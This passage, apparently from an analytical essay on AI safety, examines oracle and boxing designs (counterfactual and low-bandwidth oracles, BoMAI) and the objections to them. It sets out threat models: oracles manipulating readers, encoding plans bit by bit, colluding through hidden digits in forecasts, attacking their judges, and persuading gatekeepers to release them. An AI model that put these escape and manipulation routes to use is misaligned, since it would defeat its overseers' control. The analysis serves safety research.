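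The second oracle can still do some harm, although Armstrong and O'Rourke say that there is no problem once the users can verify the first half. After an honest 01001, the second oracle's 32 options complete the answers numbered 288 to 319. If a dangerous message is among them, the oracle can choose it without any help. With one dangerous message and random numbering, the chance that it is among them is 31 in 1,023, or 1 in 33. Splitting the answer and checking the first half makes the danger much less likely, but the users would need to check the remaining 32 complete answers to remove it.

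Checking each piece also takes time. If users need a year to judge each of ten pieces, the full answer takes ten years. A contest entrant who posts as sandfort suggested combining the two designs to avoid the wait. Each oracle in a series still chooses from a short list, but people score its answer only in a rare erasure, and the first erasure ends the series. If each answer has a 1% chance of erasure, a series of ten finishes about 90% of the time, and people almost never have to score a piece. The entrant claimed only that this arrangement saves work, not that it adds safety.

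### Steering people with "yes" and "no"

Critics had doubts about short answers before anyone designed the low-bandwidth oracle. In their 2012 survey, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom considered restricting an oracle's output and warned that even repeated answers of "undetermined" could steer people. A laboratory that asked about five drugs and got "undetermined" for all but the fifth would probably move its staff and money to that drug, although none of the oracle's answers about the other four was false or alarming.

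In the definition of top answer preserving, the blank answer ∅ is meant to be a neutral baseline. Users who know that the oracle chose to stay silent can infer something from its silence, so ∅ has to mean that they heard nothing from the oracle and drew no conclusion from that.

The argument that a yes/no oracle can steer events over many questions has four steps:

1. The oracle cares about an outcome that lies many questions ahead.
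2. It answers truthfully until people rely on it.
3. Any plan can be written as a string of ones and zeros, and each answer supplies one digit. Twenty answers are enough to pick out one plan among 1,048,576.
4. People act on the answers. By choosing when to mislead them, the oracle can lead them to carry out a plan that none of them has seen as a whole.

The third step establishes only how much information the answers can carry, and the argument needs more than that. People rarely ask an oracle for the digits of a plan, so what it can bring about depends on the questions they ask. A patient oracle that understood its users well might still find a way to carry out a plan through its answers to those questions, and it could try in every conversation.

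Armstrong and O'Rourke accept the danger, which they compare to collusion between several oracles, and say it is crucial that the reward be episodic. An episodic reward removes the first step of the argument, so the oracle has no reason to build up trust for a later deception. It also has no reason to arrange for an easier question next time, a possibility that one commenter on *Contest* raised.

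An episodic reward does nothing about a user with bad intentions. Such a user could obtain a destructive program by asking whether each digit in turn is a 1. The oracle would answer truthfully and have no plan of its own. Having to score each answer would slow this user down, since the oracle has no incentive to get a digit right if nobody can check it.

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, suggested in 2012 another precaution, resetting the oracle after every answer. A reset deletes what the oracle has learned from its users, so it cannot keep track of a long manipulation or improve its understanding of them over time. But a reset does not change the oracle's goals. If the oracle has a goal that takes many questions to reach, each fresh copy has the same goal and can work out the same plan from the beginning. The questions may even reveal how far the plan has progressed, since people mention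 dates and earlier results.

An episodic reward changes the oracle's motive without erasing its memory. Designers could also erase the memory, but an oracle that forgets everything cannot learn from its mistakes.

### A sealed room that ends the episode when it opens

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter propose Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), an agent that keeps its memory but pursues reward only within the current episode. They wanted it to be able to hold a long conversation, write arguments and propose research, so they could not limit it to a short list of answers. They cite the 2012 survey and Bostrom's book.

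Cohen and colleagues begin by conceding to the critics that a sufficiently capable system that maximises its long-term reward would, if it could, take over the world, remove anyone able to interfere, and set its own reward to the maximum. They call this "just the correct way for a reward maximizer to behave", and they expect it of AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent, on which they based their own design.

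Their design changes what the agent can gain. The computer stands in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step the agent displays text up to a fixed length, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. Each episode has a fixed number of steps, and the agent remembers them afterwards and learns from them. The operator opens the door by pressing a button, which ends the episode before the door moves. If the operator presses it after 60 steps out of 100, the agent receives an empty reply and a reward of 0 for each of the other 40. The next episode begins only when an operator returns and starts it, which locks the door again.

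The argument for safety follows from the order of events:

- The agent chooses its actions only to maximise reward in the current episode.
- It cannot affect the outside world until the operator leaves the room.
- By then, it has already received all the reward for that episode.
- So nothing it could bring about outside would increase the reward it is pursuing.

The operator may leave the room with a proposal that changes the world, but the agent has no reason to care how the world changes. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent "unambitious". Inside the room, it still has a motive to influence the operator, because the operator types in the reward. The argument also assumes that no information can leave the room and that nobody has tampered with the computer, although Cohen and colleagues do propose a design for the room.

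This design uses a human operator because nobody knows how to write a program that can judge how good an argument is or how promising a research agenda is. Cohen and colleagues say that an automated program could give the reward for simple tasks. The operator is therefore not a safety measure, unlike the short list.

### How the agent learns

The agent starts without knowing how its world works. It considers a huge collection of world-models, which are programs that predict the next reply and reward from everything that has happened so far. It assigns each model a probability, which it updates after every observation. At the start of an episode, it picks the most probable model and plans with it.

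In some episodes a human mentor, who is not the operator, chooses the actions instead. The agent hands over control with a probability proportional to how much it expects to learn, up to a maximum of 1. Cohen and colleagues prove that the sum of the squares of this probability over all episodes has a finite expected value. The probability must therefore shrink towards zero, though Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) note in an extended journal version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, that it need not do so uniformly. The mentor may never become entirely unnecessary. If the probability were 1/n in episode n, which would satisfy the theorem, the agent would call on the mentor about 14 times in the first million episodes.

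Cohen and colleagues also prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. Both results assume that the agent's hypotheses include the true world-model and the mentor's true way of choosing actions. Guaranteeing this requires so many hypotheses that no real computer could run the agent, which would have to simulate the entire world along with many alternatives. The researchers call the design "not remotely tractable".

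### Why it prefers models that need little memory

Accurate predictions are not enough to make the agent unambitious. Cohen and colleagues point out that two world-models could fit all of its experience equally well, one in which the reward is the number the operator types and another in which it is the number stored in the computer's memory. These numbers are the same as long as nobody has tampered with the memory.

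The two models make different predictions about a plan that the agent has never tried. Suppose it tricks the operator into starting a process outside the room that later changes the stored number. This would gain the agent nothing under the first model but could produce the highest possible reward under the second, so an agent that planned with the second model would have a motive to affect the outside world after all. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a reassuring causal diagram does not guarantee safe behaviour, because the agent acts on its own model of the world.

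Their solution is to make the agent prefer models that use little memory during an episode. Each model may use only ℓ cells of working memory during an episode, but any amount between episodes. A model's initial probability is proportional to β^ℓ, where β is a number between 0 and 1. Ten extra cells make this probability 1,024 times smaller if β = 0.5, and ten billion times smaller if β = 0.1.

A harmless model can use less memory. Since no information crosses the walls, it can treat the outside world as frozen until the door opens, and then compute everything that has happened there when memory is unlimited. A model in which outside events affect the current reward has to track those events during the episode, which should take extra memory. The penalty would then favour the harmless model, even though the two predict equally well.

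### What the theorem proves

Cohen and colleagues call a world-model "benign" if the reward it predicts does not depend on outside events that the agent's actions in the current episode have caused. Their safety theorem states that

lim (β → 0) P(from some episode onwards, every model the agent plans with is benign) = 1

Designers can be 99% confident that the agent will eventually become unambitious if they make β small enough, but some chance of failure may remain for any fixed β.

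The proof combines two results with an assumption. First, the agent's chosen model eventually predicts the results of the agent's behaviour as accurately as anyone likes. Second, with a severe enough penalty, the chosen model eventually uses no more memory than the true one, with a probability as close to 1 as the designers want. Cohen and colleagues then assume that any model that is accurate enough but not benign uses more memory than the true one, which they call the Space Requirements Assumption. If the agent chose such a model late in its life, the model would have to use both more memory than the true one and no more than it, which is impossible.

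The theorem depends heavily on that assumption. Cohen and colleagues looked for evidence in a public leaderboard of programs that play games and solve control problems. Among programs that scored above the median, memory use increased with the size of the environment. They present this only as a sign that the assumption can be tested. The leaderboard doesn't compare two equally accurate models of the same room, one of which also tracks the world outside, which is the comparison that matters. It therefore can't rule out that a dangerous model could use a crude summary of outside events that takes very little memory.

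### What "asymptotically" leaves unprotected

The theorem guarantees that a safe period will probably begin, but sets no limit on when. It would still hold for an agent that planned with a dangerous model for its first million episodes. The operators also could not easily tell when the danger had passed. In the journal version, Cohen and colleagues treat the agent's model as a black box, since it need not represent the world in a way that people would recognise.

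The paper acknowledges that its claims about this early period are only informal. The agent should learn quickly that it receives no more reward once someone opens the door, and the mentor could reinforce this by opening the door early. Because the agent never observes the outside world directly, it should take much longer to learn enough to form elaborate plans about it, and by then it would have no motive to do so.

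This is plausible for an agent that might expect more reward after the door opens. It is less convincing for the model in which the reward is the stored number, because opening the door early looks the same under both models unless someone also tampers with the memory. The mentor's episodes would not distinguish the two models either, and the agent would have no reason to ask for help on this point, since it calls the mentor when it expects to learn something. Only the memory penalty favours the harmless model.

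A stronger penalty makes eventual safety more certain, but it could also prolong the period in which the agent is still learning what its world is like. The true model needs some memory too, so reducing β makes it less probable at the start. Cohen and colleagues' upper limit on the agent's exploration grows as that initial probability shrinks.

All three designs use episodes, but they restrict different things:

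| Design | Reward | Answers allowed | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual oracle | Zero for any answer that people read; an automated judge scores the rest | Any length, if the judge can score them | One episode, which ends before anyone reads the answer, or after scoring if nobody will |
| Low-bandwidth oracle | Depends on what happens after people read the answer | Only entries on the approved list | One episode, which ends when people have paid the reward |
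| Boxed myopic agent | The operator pays it during the conversation | Any text, up to a fixed length per step | One episode, which ends before the door opens |

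## Objection one: an oracle can manipulate people through its answers

An oracle that earns its score from answers people read can do better by influencing its readers. The critics' argument that a capable oracle would manipulate people in this way has three premises:

1. The oracle's score depends on what happens after people read its answer.
2. Some of the answers it could give would change what happens in its favour.
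3. A capable oracle can find those answers.

If all three hold, and the oracle chooses the answer with the highest expected score, it will give one of those answers. It needs no hostility towards people to do this, since a score for accuracy or helpfulness is enough. The designers of 2017 to 2019 did not dispute that an oracle would choose this way. Armstrong and O'Rourke model their oracle as a reward maximiser, as do Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter with their boxed agent.

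### The patient with no hope

Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* gives an example slightly simplified from one by a commenter called Viliam_Bur. A patient asks a planning oracle for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The oracle answers that there is no way, that the patient will unavoidably die soon, and that this report is 99.999% reliable. The patient despairs and commits suicide. The answer has then eliminated the disease at no cost, and its forecast of an early death was correct.

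The example shows what can go wrong when the score measures the accuracy of what the oracle tells the patient. Yudkowsky then considered scores that measured how good the outcome was or how happy the patient was. With the first, the oracle might say something false that led the patient to do whatever the oracle counted as good. With the second, the highest-scoring answer might be one that persuaded the patient to take drugs. He did not claim that any particular failure was certain. But changing what the score measures doesn't remove the problem as long as the score depends on what happens after the patient reads the answer.

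An oracle might also manipulate people into letting it out. Security specialists call this social engineering, in which an attacker gets past a barrier by manipulating the people who guard it. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom discussed it in their 2012 survey, which Armstrong and O'Rourke cite when they list the methods an oracle could use on its controllers.

The two kinds of manipulation require different motives. An oracle seeks release only if it expects a higher reward outside the box than inside it. The patient's oracle could gain from its answer without ever leaving the box, so better guards would not have helped the patient.

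A third kind of harm requires no motive. An honest answer can hurt the person who reads it or help that person hurt others. This harm doesn't depend on any of the three premises, so a design that defeats the argument about manipulation may not reduce it.

*Predicting perverse donors*, a post on LessWrong, narrows down what the second and third premises require of a system that only makes predictions. Such a system cannot act directly, but a strange prediction might lead people to do things they would never otherwise have considered. Whether the system would make one depends on how reliably strange predictions come true compared with ordinary ones, and on whether it can explore the strange ones well enough to find any that do. According to the post, the first is very hard to judge. A forecast that sales will rise by 2% may be nearly certain to come true on its own, and an oracle whose expected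 score is already almost perfect could improve it very little with a bizarre alternative.

### Which premise each design attacks

The counterfactual oracle removes the first premise. To ask it about the patient, users would need a question that an automated judge can score, such as whether the patient will be alive in a year. Suppose the chance of survival is 70% if the patient hears nothing. An oracle scored on published answers could announce a 0% chance and, if the patient then gave up and died, receive a perfect score of 0 under negative squared error. The counterfactual oracle is scored only when the patient never sees the forecast, so announcing 0% would score −0.7 on average, while announcing the true 70% would average −0.21.

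A mechanism defeats this premise if the oracle cannot influence the judge that scores its answers. Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, challenged this condition in a comment on *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*. He pointed out that a physical system computes the score, and that the oracle's output is not causally independent of that system. Wei Dai replied that a simple comparison between a stored answer and an independently produced label should be much harder to attack than a human reader. That seems right, but it makes the condition easier to meet without guaranteeing that it holds.

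The low-bandwidth oracle weakens the second premise but not the first. If the patient's doctors approve a list of five treatments, the oracle cannot write a hopeless message, because none is on the list. But it can still choose a treatment for the wrong reason. If it is rewarded for getting rid of the disease cheaply, and one of the five treatments often kills the patient, it may recommend that one. The list defeats the second premise only if the doctors have considered what each entry would lead to, as well as how it reads.

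For the boxed myopic agent, the first premise is true only of what happens before the door opens, while the operator is in the room reading the agent's text and giving it rewards.

Armstrong and O'Rourke accept the third premise in full for both of their designs, since their worst case includes an oracle of unlimited intelligence. They also mention a present-day case, news aggregation programs that feed users stories reinforcing what they already think, and call these programs very weak manipulative oracles.

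### How well AI can persuade people now

In 2017 the third premise was mostly a guess about the future. Researchers have since measured how well existing systems persuade people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison with skilled humans, reports four preregistered experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

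In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions on a scale from 0 to 100. Each then had a text conversation with a randomly assigned AI or human persuader and rated the same position again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics, and the researchers measured every effect against that group.

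The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters picked the issues they expected to argue best, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. A later experiment added professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The AI systems came from several companies, and Claude Opus 4.6 performed best.

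| Human persuaders | Shift they produced, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them, review how their earlier conversations had gone, and see what the AI would have written in their place. After this coaching, the debaters shifted opinions by 9.7 points, still 4.1 points less than the AI did. The AI lost its lead only when the researchers held it to roughly a debater's length and speed, about 50 words every minute and a half, instead of its usual 294 words per reply in under a second. It then did as well as the coached debaters, and the number of checkable factual claims in each conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the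 groups of persuaders, human and AI, this number closely tracked how far opinions moved.

Accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about the same amount of persuasion. The share of false claims in a conversation was also almost unrelated to whether participants thought their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05). This matters for any safeguard that relies on readers to notice when an oracle misleads them.

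In the last experiment, which measured behavior, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence over the control group, and a conversation with a professional canvasser raised them by 6.6 pence.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. That would reassure people who worry about slow changes in public opinion more than people who worry that an AI will persuade someone to release it, since someone who lets the AI out for ten minutes may regret it the next day but be unable to undo it.

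The results support a moderate form of the third premise. Existing systems can shift people's views further than experts can. But an average shift of 13 points on a policy question, among volunteers with no particular reason to resist, is far from showing that some answer will always get the oracle released, as Armstrong and O'Rourke assume. The experiment with the slower AI also gives some support for limiting an oracle's output, though 50 words carry far more information than a choice from a short list, and 50 words at a time were enough to match the debaters.

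The experiments do not bear on the first two premises, because the researchers told the AI what to argue for and how, and so measured what a system can do on request. A system has an incentive to manipulate when its own score goes up if people react in a certain way, whether or not anybody asked for persuasion. A chatbot can be an excellent persuader without having this incentive. The news programs in Armstrong and O'Rourke's example have it if they choose stories by how often people click, although they cannot compose an argument. The critics' argument needs a system with both the ability to persuade and the incentive to manipulate, and the counterfactual oracle addresses only the incentive. If it produced a persuasive text for some other reason, that text would be just as persuasive as one from any other system of its ability.

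### Dangerous messages found by chance

An oracle might produce a persuasive text by accident. An untrained counterfactual oracle tries out answers more or less at random, and people read most of them. Critics pointed out in 2019 that it might produce a message that convinces its readers to release it, or one that contains the code of another AI for them to run. The early shutdown would not help, because the text itself would be dangerous to read or run.

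If the answers are random, the chance that one will manipulate its reader is negligible. There are about 10²⁸⁶ strings of 200 characters made from 26 letters and a space. Even if 10¹⁰⁰ of them would persuade a reader to do something disastrous, a random string would be one of these only once in 10¹⁸⁶ attempts. Training wouldn't improve the odds, because a message that half persuades its readers gets the same reward of zero as any other answer people read. A system that learns from its users' reactions, by contrast, could improve a slightly persuasive message step by step.

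The calculation does not cover an oracle that has already learned to write from human text. Its early answers would be fluent and sometimes persuasive. Training could also make its answers more persuasive, depending on the questions. Rhetoric would not improve the score of a rainfall forecast, but an oracle that predicts next month's most popular essay scores better as its answers come to resemble popular essays, which tend to be convincing.

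The best remedy is to hide every answer during an initial training period and then, once the errors are small, erase answers only occasionally, though users would have to wait longer for their first answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke's paper does not address the problem. The omission hardly matters for numerical questions, but the first long answers that people read still deserve some caution.

### Forecasts that people always read

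The low-bandwidth oracle, like any forecaster that learns from published answers, still has an incentive to influence the outcomes it predicts. It may look for a self-confirming prediction, although its best answer need not be one. *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, an online essay, points out that an oracle's attempts to make the world more predictable can be dangerous even if its forecast does not exactly come true. Suppose, for example, that a bank's probability of failing is 0.1 + 0.8 × the probability the oracle announces. A forecast of 50% comes true exactly, since 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5, but its average score under the negative squared error is −0.25. Announcing certain failure raises the real probability to 90% and scores −0.1 on average, and so does announcing certain survival, which lowers it to 10%. Either extreme therefore scores better than the only self-confirming forecast, and the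 oracle has no reason to choose the one that makes the bank likely to survive. The bank question fails Armstrong and O'Rourke's test of whether the best answer survives publication, so users should put it to a counterfactual oracle instead of a low-bandwidth one.

### Several oracles with separate erasures

Rival firms' counterfactual oracles can form the same kind of loop, because each learns from outcomes that the other's published forecasts have influenced. For example, two firms might forecast profits in Armstrong and O'Rourke's invented market, with readers responding to either firm's forecast as they would to a single oracle's.

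The size of the error depends on how often both answers disappear together. Let p be each firm's probability of erasure, u the profit if nobody hears any forecast, and x the forecast on which both oracles settle. In an episode that the first firm erases, the second firm also erases with probability p, and the profit is u. Otherwise the profit follows the market's formula, 0.7u + 0.6x. The forecasts stop changing when

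x = p · u + (1 − p) · (0.7u + 0.6x)

For the company with an unseen profit of 6, an erasure probability of 1% gives x ≈ 10.4. An ordinary forecaster would reach 10.5, so the design loses nearly all of its benefit. Even if each firm erased half its answers, x would be about 7.3.

Neither oracle here is trying to manipulate anyone, but a more sophisticated pair might. Each could use the last few digits of its forecast to encode a design for an AI that would give the other oracle the highest possible reward. When one firm erased its oracle's answer, people would read the other firm's, build the AI, and so reward the oracle whose answer had been erased. An oracle gains nothing directly from its own message, so it has a reason to take part only if it reasons that a similar oracle will probably make the same choice. An oracle that considers only the effects its own answer causes would not take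 part, but Armstrong and O'Rourke do not say which kind of reasoning theirs would use. Building only one oracle would not rule this out if that oracle suspected there were others.

Having all the oracles share one random device solves both problems. Their answers then disappear together, so no forecast reaches the public in the episodes that count, and x in the example returns to 6. A single company could arrange this easily. Competing firms would have to agree on the device and accept losing their forecasts at the same time, and someone would have to know about every oracle in use. The 2017 paper's rule against consulting a second oracle does not cover other people's oracles.

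### Messages from a future AI

One remaining problem came up in the discussion below Armstrong's *Contest*. An entrant proposed that the users of a counterfactual oracle promise that, if they heard nothing from it, they would write themselves a message a week after asking, with whatever they would most like to have known at the start. The oracle would predict that message. Its prediction could contain scientific results or the location of a coming disaster.

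The entrant also saw a problem with this. Suppose that, in the world where the oracle's answer stays hidden, a hostile AI takes over before the week ends and writes the message. The oracle predicts that message accurately and, in the far more common episodes without an erasure, shows it to people in a world where the hostile AI does not exist yet. The message might persuade them to build that AI, so even an accurate prediction can pass on another agent's manipulation.

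A relay would make this worse, because the people who write next week's message will probably have read another oracle's prediction of the following week's message, and so on. If a hostile AI has a 0.1% chance of appearing in any given week, a single prediction carries that risk, but a chain of 52 predictions, which reaches a year ahead, carries a risk of about 5%.

Wei Dai's list of unsolved problems includes a related one he calls "reward takeover". Suppose a hostile AI gains control of the judge after an erasure and finds the hidden answer in its records. The AI could give the oracle the maximum reward if that answer, had people read it, would have helped launch the AI sooner. An oracle that foresaw this would have a motive to give such an answer. The proof that the counterfactual oracle is honest assumes that hidden answers have no effect on the outcome. A hostile AI that reads them later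 would make that assumption false and, in effect, restore the first premise.

For either route to work, the future AI has to care about a world other than its own. It exists where the erasure happened, but the message can only help it where the erasure did not happen. A reply in the discussion compared this to "counterfactual mugging", a decision theory puzzle in which a reliable predictor tosses a coin and asks you for money if it lands tails. The predictor explains that, on heads, it would have paid you a large sum if it had expected you to hand over the money on tails. Someone who thinks only about the actual toss keeps the money. A hostile AI that reasoned in the same way would not put any effort into a world where it doesn't exist. But there is no guarantee that it would reason this way, and writing a message would take very little effort.

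The participants also considered practical precautions. One was to use oracles that predict only a short way ahead, which gives a hostile AI less time to appear. But the entrant thought that people would be tempted to extend the range, and that preventing relays this way would take worldwide coordination. A later suggestion was to stop using oracles after an erasure for as long as the erased prediction was meant to cover. The people who write the message would then have no oracle's text to pass on, which would break the relay. Clients who lose access could be compensated through a kind of "erasure insurance", which should be cheap because erasures are rare. The entrant called this a big improvement.

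The rule does not stop a message from an AI that appears within a single prediction's range. Narrow questions reduce that risk, since a forecast of tomorrow's temperature leaves little room for persuasive text. The risk is also limited because an oracle can pass on messages only from an AI that would have appeared in the world without the oracle's answer. Passing on such a message can still bring a disaster forward, and perhaps spread it to worlds that would have escaped it. The entrant concluded at first that people should not use oracles with long answers at all. Another participant objected that using them might still be the best choice in some circumstances. Armstrong and O'Rourke had not addressed the problem in their paper.

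### True answers that do harm

Suppose a counterfactual oracle honestly and correctly estimates a 20% chance of a petrol shortage next month if nobody hears its forecast. A newspaper prints the forecast, drivers fill their tanks, and the petrol stations run dry within days. The oracle had nothing to gain from the shortage, but publishing its forecast still harmed the drivers.

An oracle with no incentive to manipulate people should still do this kind of harm less often than one that has one. A manipulative oracle searches for answers by their effects, so it is likely to find a damaging answer if that answer would improve its score. The counterfactual oracle searches for the accurate answer, and whether that answer does damage depends on the question and the readers. Human experts run the same risk when they publish forecasts, which they sometimes show to a few officials first.

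Armstrong suggests detecting some of these cases by having his sequence predictor make two forecasts, one that assumes an erasure and one that does not. A large gap between them shows that reading the answer could greatly change the outcome. If the petrol forecast is 20% with an erasure and 90% without one, a program could withhold the forecast from the newspaper and alert an official. But the forecast without an erasure has to take account of its own publication, and Armstrong notes that people usually have no idea where a self-confirming prediction lies unless they understand the world's structure very well. The comparison also covers only the quantity being forecast, so it would miss the harm if a forecast of a patient's death left the date unchanged but ruined the months before it.

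A correct answer that helps an attacker, such as instructions for making a poison, is a harder case because there is no gap to detect and no reward to adjust. The people who approve a low-bandwidth oracle's list of possible answers can leave such answers out. A counterfactual oracle has no list, so its owners have to control who can use it and what they can ask about. Armstrong and O'Rourke did not address malicious users.

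### The price in usefulness

The counterfactual oracle's main drawback is that its answers describe a world in which nobody heard them, and no extra training can fix this. Armstrong concedes in *Contest* that such an answer "might not even mean anything real to us". He adds that users of either of his designs cannot ask whatever they like, or hold a long discussion to clarify what a question means.

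The loss is greatest when people want to act on the answer. A minister who asks how many people will catch influenza this winter learns how many would have caught it if the ministry had received no answer. If the minister then orders more vaccine, the forecast goes out of date. It was still worth having, but the minister would also like to know how many people will catch influenza once the extra vaccine is available, and the oracle has not estimated that.

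Users can recover part of this by committing to an action if the answer is erased. Armstrong applies this to the funder with a million AI safety projects. The funder promises that, after an erasure, it will pick two teams at random, support both for a year and compare their work. The oracle must name the team it expects to beat its rivals most consistently. The answer now concerns the effects of funding, which is what the funder wanted to know. This requires the funder to actually spend a year's money on two random teams whenever an erasure occurs. A random pair from a million will almost never include any given team, so the oracle gets very little direct evidence about each one and has to generalise from the teams the funder did test.

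The best questions avoid the difficulty by asking for something that is equally good in both worlds. When Armstrong judged the contest in 2020, he found that the strongest suggestions for the counterfactual oracle asked what people would have produced by doing the work themselves. A proof that mathematicians would have found next year without the oracle is still valid if they read it today. One entry proposed asking for the best posts that would appear in some future period on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for safety researchers. After an erasure, the judge would wait for the real posts and measure how similar the oracle's versions were to them.

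This kind of question has its own weaknesses. The program that measures similarity is more complicated than a subtraction, and the entrant acknowledged that the oracle might attack it. Wei Dai also worried that an oracle that cannot predict human authors exactly might end up predicting authors who resemble humans but have different values. And because the answers are long texts from the future, they could contain a message from a hostile AI. Someone asked what would happen if another AI had written some of the forum posts to manipulate their readers. The proposed fix was to have the oracle predict a private forum inside a research team, where an outsider would find it harder to post.

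## Objection two: a confined AI can get out of its box

An oracle's box can fail at the barrier, the guard or the judge. Suppose the oracle that forecasts a share price runs on a computer in a locked room. The barrier fails if the oracle uses a flaw in the hardware or software around it to send a signal out. The guard fails if an answer leads a technician to connect the computer to the internet. The judge fails if the oracle can change the number that records its reward, which doesn't require anything to leave the room.

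A single failure of confinement is enough for an AI trying to escape. In their 2012 survey, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom therefore treated physical confinement as necessary but insufficient. Physical barriers do not stop an oracle from manipulating the technician who reads its answers, and someone has to read them for the oracle to be useful.

The critics' argument also holds only if the AI gains something by getting out. The reward formula determines what an oracle gains, and Armstrong and O'Rourke, like Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, concentrated on changing that formula.

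### The AI-box experiments

Some people who favoured boxing said they could refuse to let an AI out, whatever it typed. In 2002, Yudkowsky offered to test this by playing the AI himself in a private text chat. The other person played the "gatekeeper", who could release it. They had to talk for at least two hours, and Yudkowsky would pay if the gatekeeper still refused. Nathan Russell played in March for $10 and David McFadzean in July for $20. Both let the AI out, according to *AI in a Box Experiment*, a post on a personal blog. Yudkowsky also describes winning both games in his essay *shut up and do the impossible*.

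Yudkowsky wrote down detailed rules only after the second game, though he says he had already been following those for the AI player. The AI player may not offer the gatekeeper real money or make real threats, and wins only if the gatekeeper voluntarily decides to release the AI. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing "You are out" does not count, and neither does handing over a blueprint that a real AI could use to get loose. The gatekeeper may resist by any means, including flat refusal, but must keep talking.

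Other rules make the gatekeeper's job harder than it would be in a real laboratory. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can say "here it is", and the game treats the cure as real. If the gatekeeper wants a week to think, the game skips ahead a week. The gatekeeper decides alone and can't talk to friends. A commenter on *i played as ai in ai box and it was generally frustrating*, an account of a later game, said they would respond to a real AI by thinking overnight and asking other smart people, which the rules do not allow. Yudkowsky suggested trying a committee of gatekeepers but said he did not have time to run such a test.

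Later results were mixed. The blog post reports that Yudkowsky won only one of three further attempts and gatekeepers won about 60% of games. Tuxedage reported two wins in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again!* and rewrote the rules after finding them inadequate. The frustrated player lost to an anonymous gatekeeper who found the game uninteresting.

Yudkowsky's AI-box games are weak evidence about how often guards would give in, and he himself called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". There were few games, and he chose opponents who advocated boxing and could not imagine an AI persuading them. Both players had to keep the conversation secret because, Yudkowsky said, people who read the winning argument would say it could never have worked on them. The secrecy also prevents anyone from checking whether that argument would work on someone guarding a real AI. A gatekeeper who released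 Yudkowsky lost only a few dollars and some pride, whereas releasing a real AI could kill people.

The two games of 2002 show that people who are confident they would refuse to release an AI may still release it. Both gatekeepers had been confident, and both gave in to a human being within an evening. Armstrong and O'Rourke mention the games in a footnote and call the success rate surprising, but their argument does not depend on it, since they assume from the start that some answer will free the oracle.

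### Why no program can check every program

If human guards are unreliable, a laboratory might instead use a program that inspects the AI and blocks anything harmful. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argued that no such program can be right in every case.

Their proof uses the halting problem. Some programs finish and others run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single program can tell which will happen for every program and every input. Now suppose someone had a checker, Harm(R, D), that could take any program R with any input D and always say correctly whether running it would harm people. The proof shows that this is impossible:

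1. Take any program T and any input I.
2. Write a new program that runs T on I in isolation, where it cannot affect anyone, and then does something that harms people.
3. The new program reaches the harmful action only if T finishes, so it is harmful exactly when T halts on I.
4. Ask the checker whether the new program is harmful. The answer also reveals whether T halts.
5. Since T and I could be anything, the checker would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved that no program can do.

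To apply this to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to run any program on input as complex as the state of the world, and that it can take at least one harmful action. A checker for such a machine would therefore have to work for all programs.

The same limit applies to properties other than harm. According to Rice's theorem (1953), no program can decide whether an arbitrary program computes a function with a given property, unless every computable function has the property or none does. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) defines alignment as a property of this kind. Under its main convention, a program is aligned only if it behaves acceptably on every possible input, so one bad answer is enough to fail.

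Alfonseca and colleagues use "containment" in an unusual sense. They call a machine containable if some control strategy blocks it when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. This definition describes a perfect filter rather than confinement. The theorem does not rule out a filter that blocks everything, which would be safe but useless.

The theorem also does not rule out a cautious filter. A laboratory could run each program in isolation for a million steps and approve only those that finish without attempting anything harmful. This filter would reject many harmless programs that need more time, but it would never approve the program in the proof, which either attempts its harmful action within the million steps or is still running when they end. Both the filter and the proof depend on the isolation working, since the proof's second step runs T where it cannot affect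 anyone, so the theorem is not evidence that an AI could escape isolation.

In the 2021 journal version of *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues conceded that researchers have found approximate methods for other undecidable problems, so in the best case people would face an arbitrarily small but positive error rate when deciding whether a machine is harmful. The 2016 version did not include this concession. A small error rate is less reassuring if a very capable AI wrote the program being checked, because the AI could look for the rare cases the checker gets wrong.

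### Safety for one particular design

The journal version received a lot of press attention, and some reports took it to mean that nobody could make advanced AI safe. Researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge accepted the mathematics but disputed that conclusion. Their *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, while engineers need to understand particular ones. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement.

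CSER also questioned the assumption that a superintelligent machine must run arbitrary programs, since its builders could design it not to. A person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out any program too, but people have reasons for choosing which calculations to do. The researchers did not claim that advanced AI would be easy to predict in practice, and they called unintended consequences a great potential source of risk.

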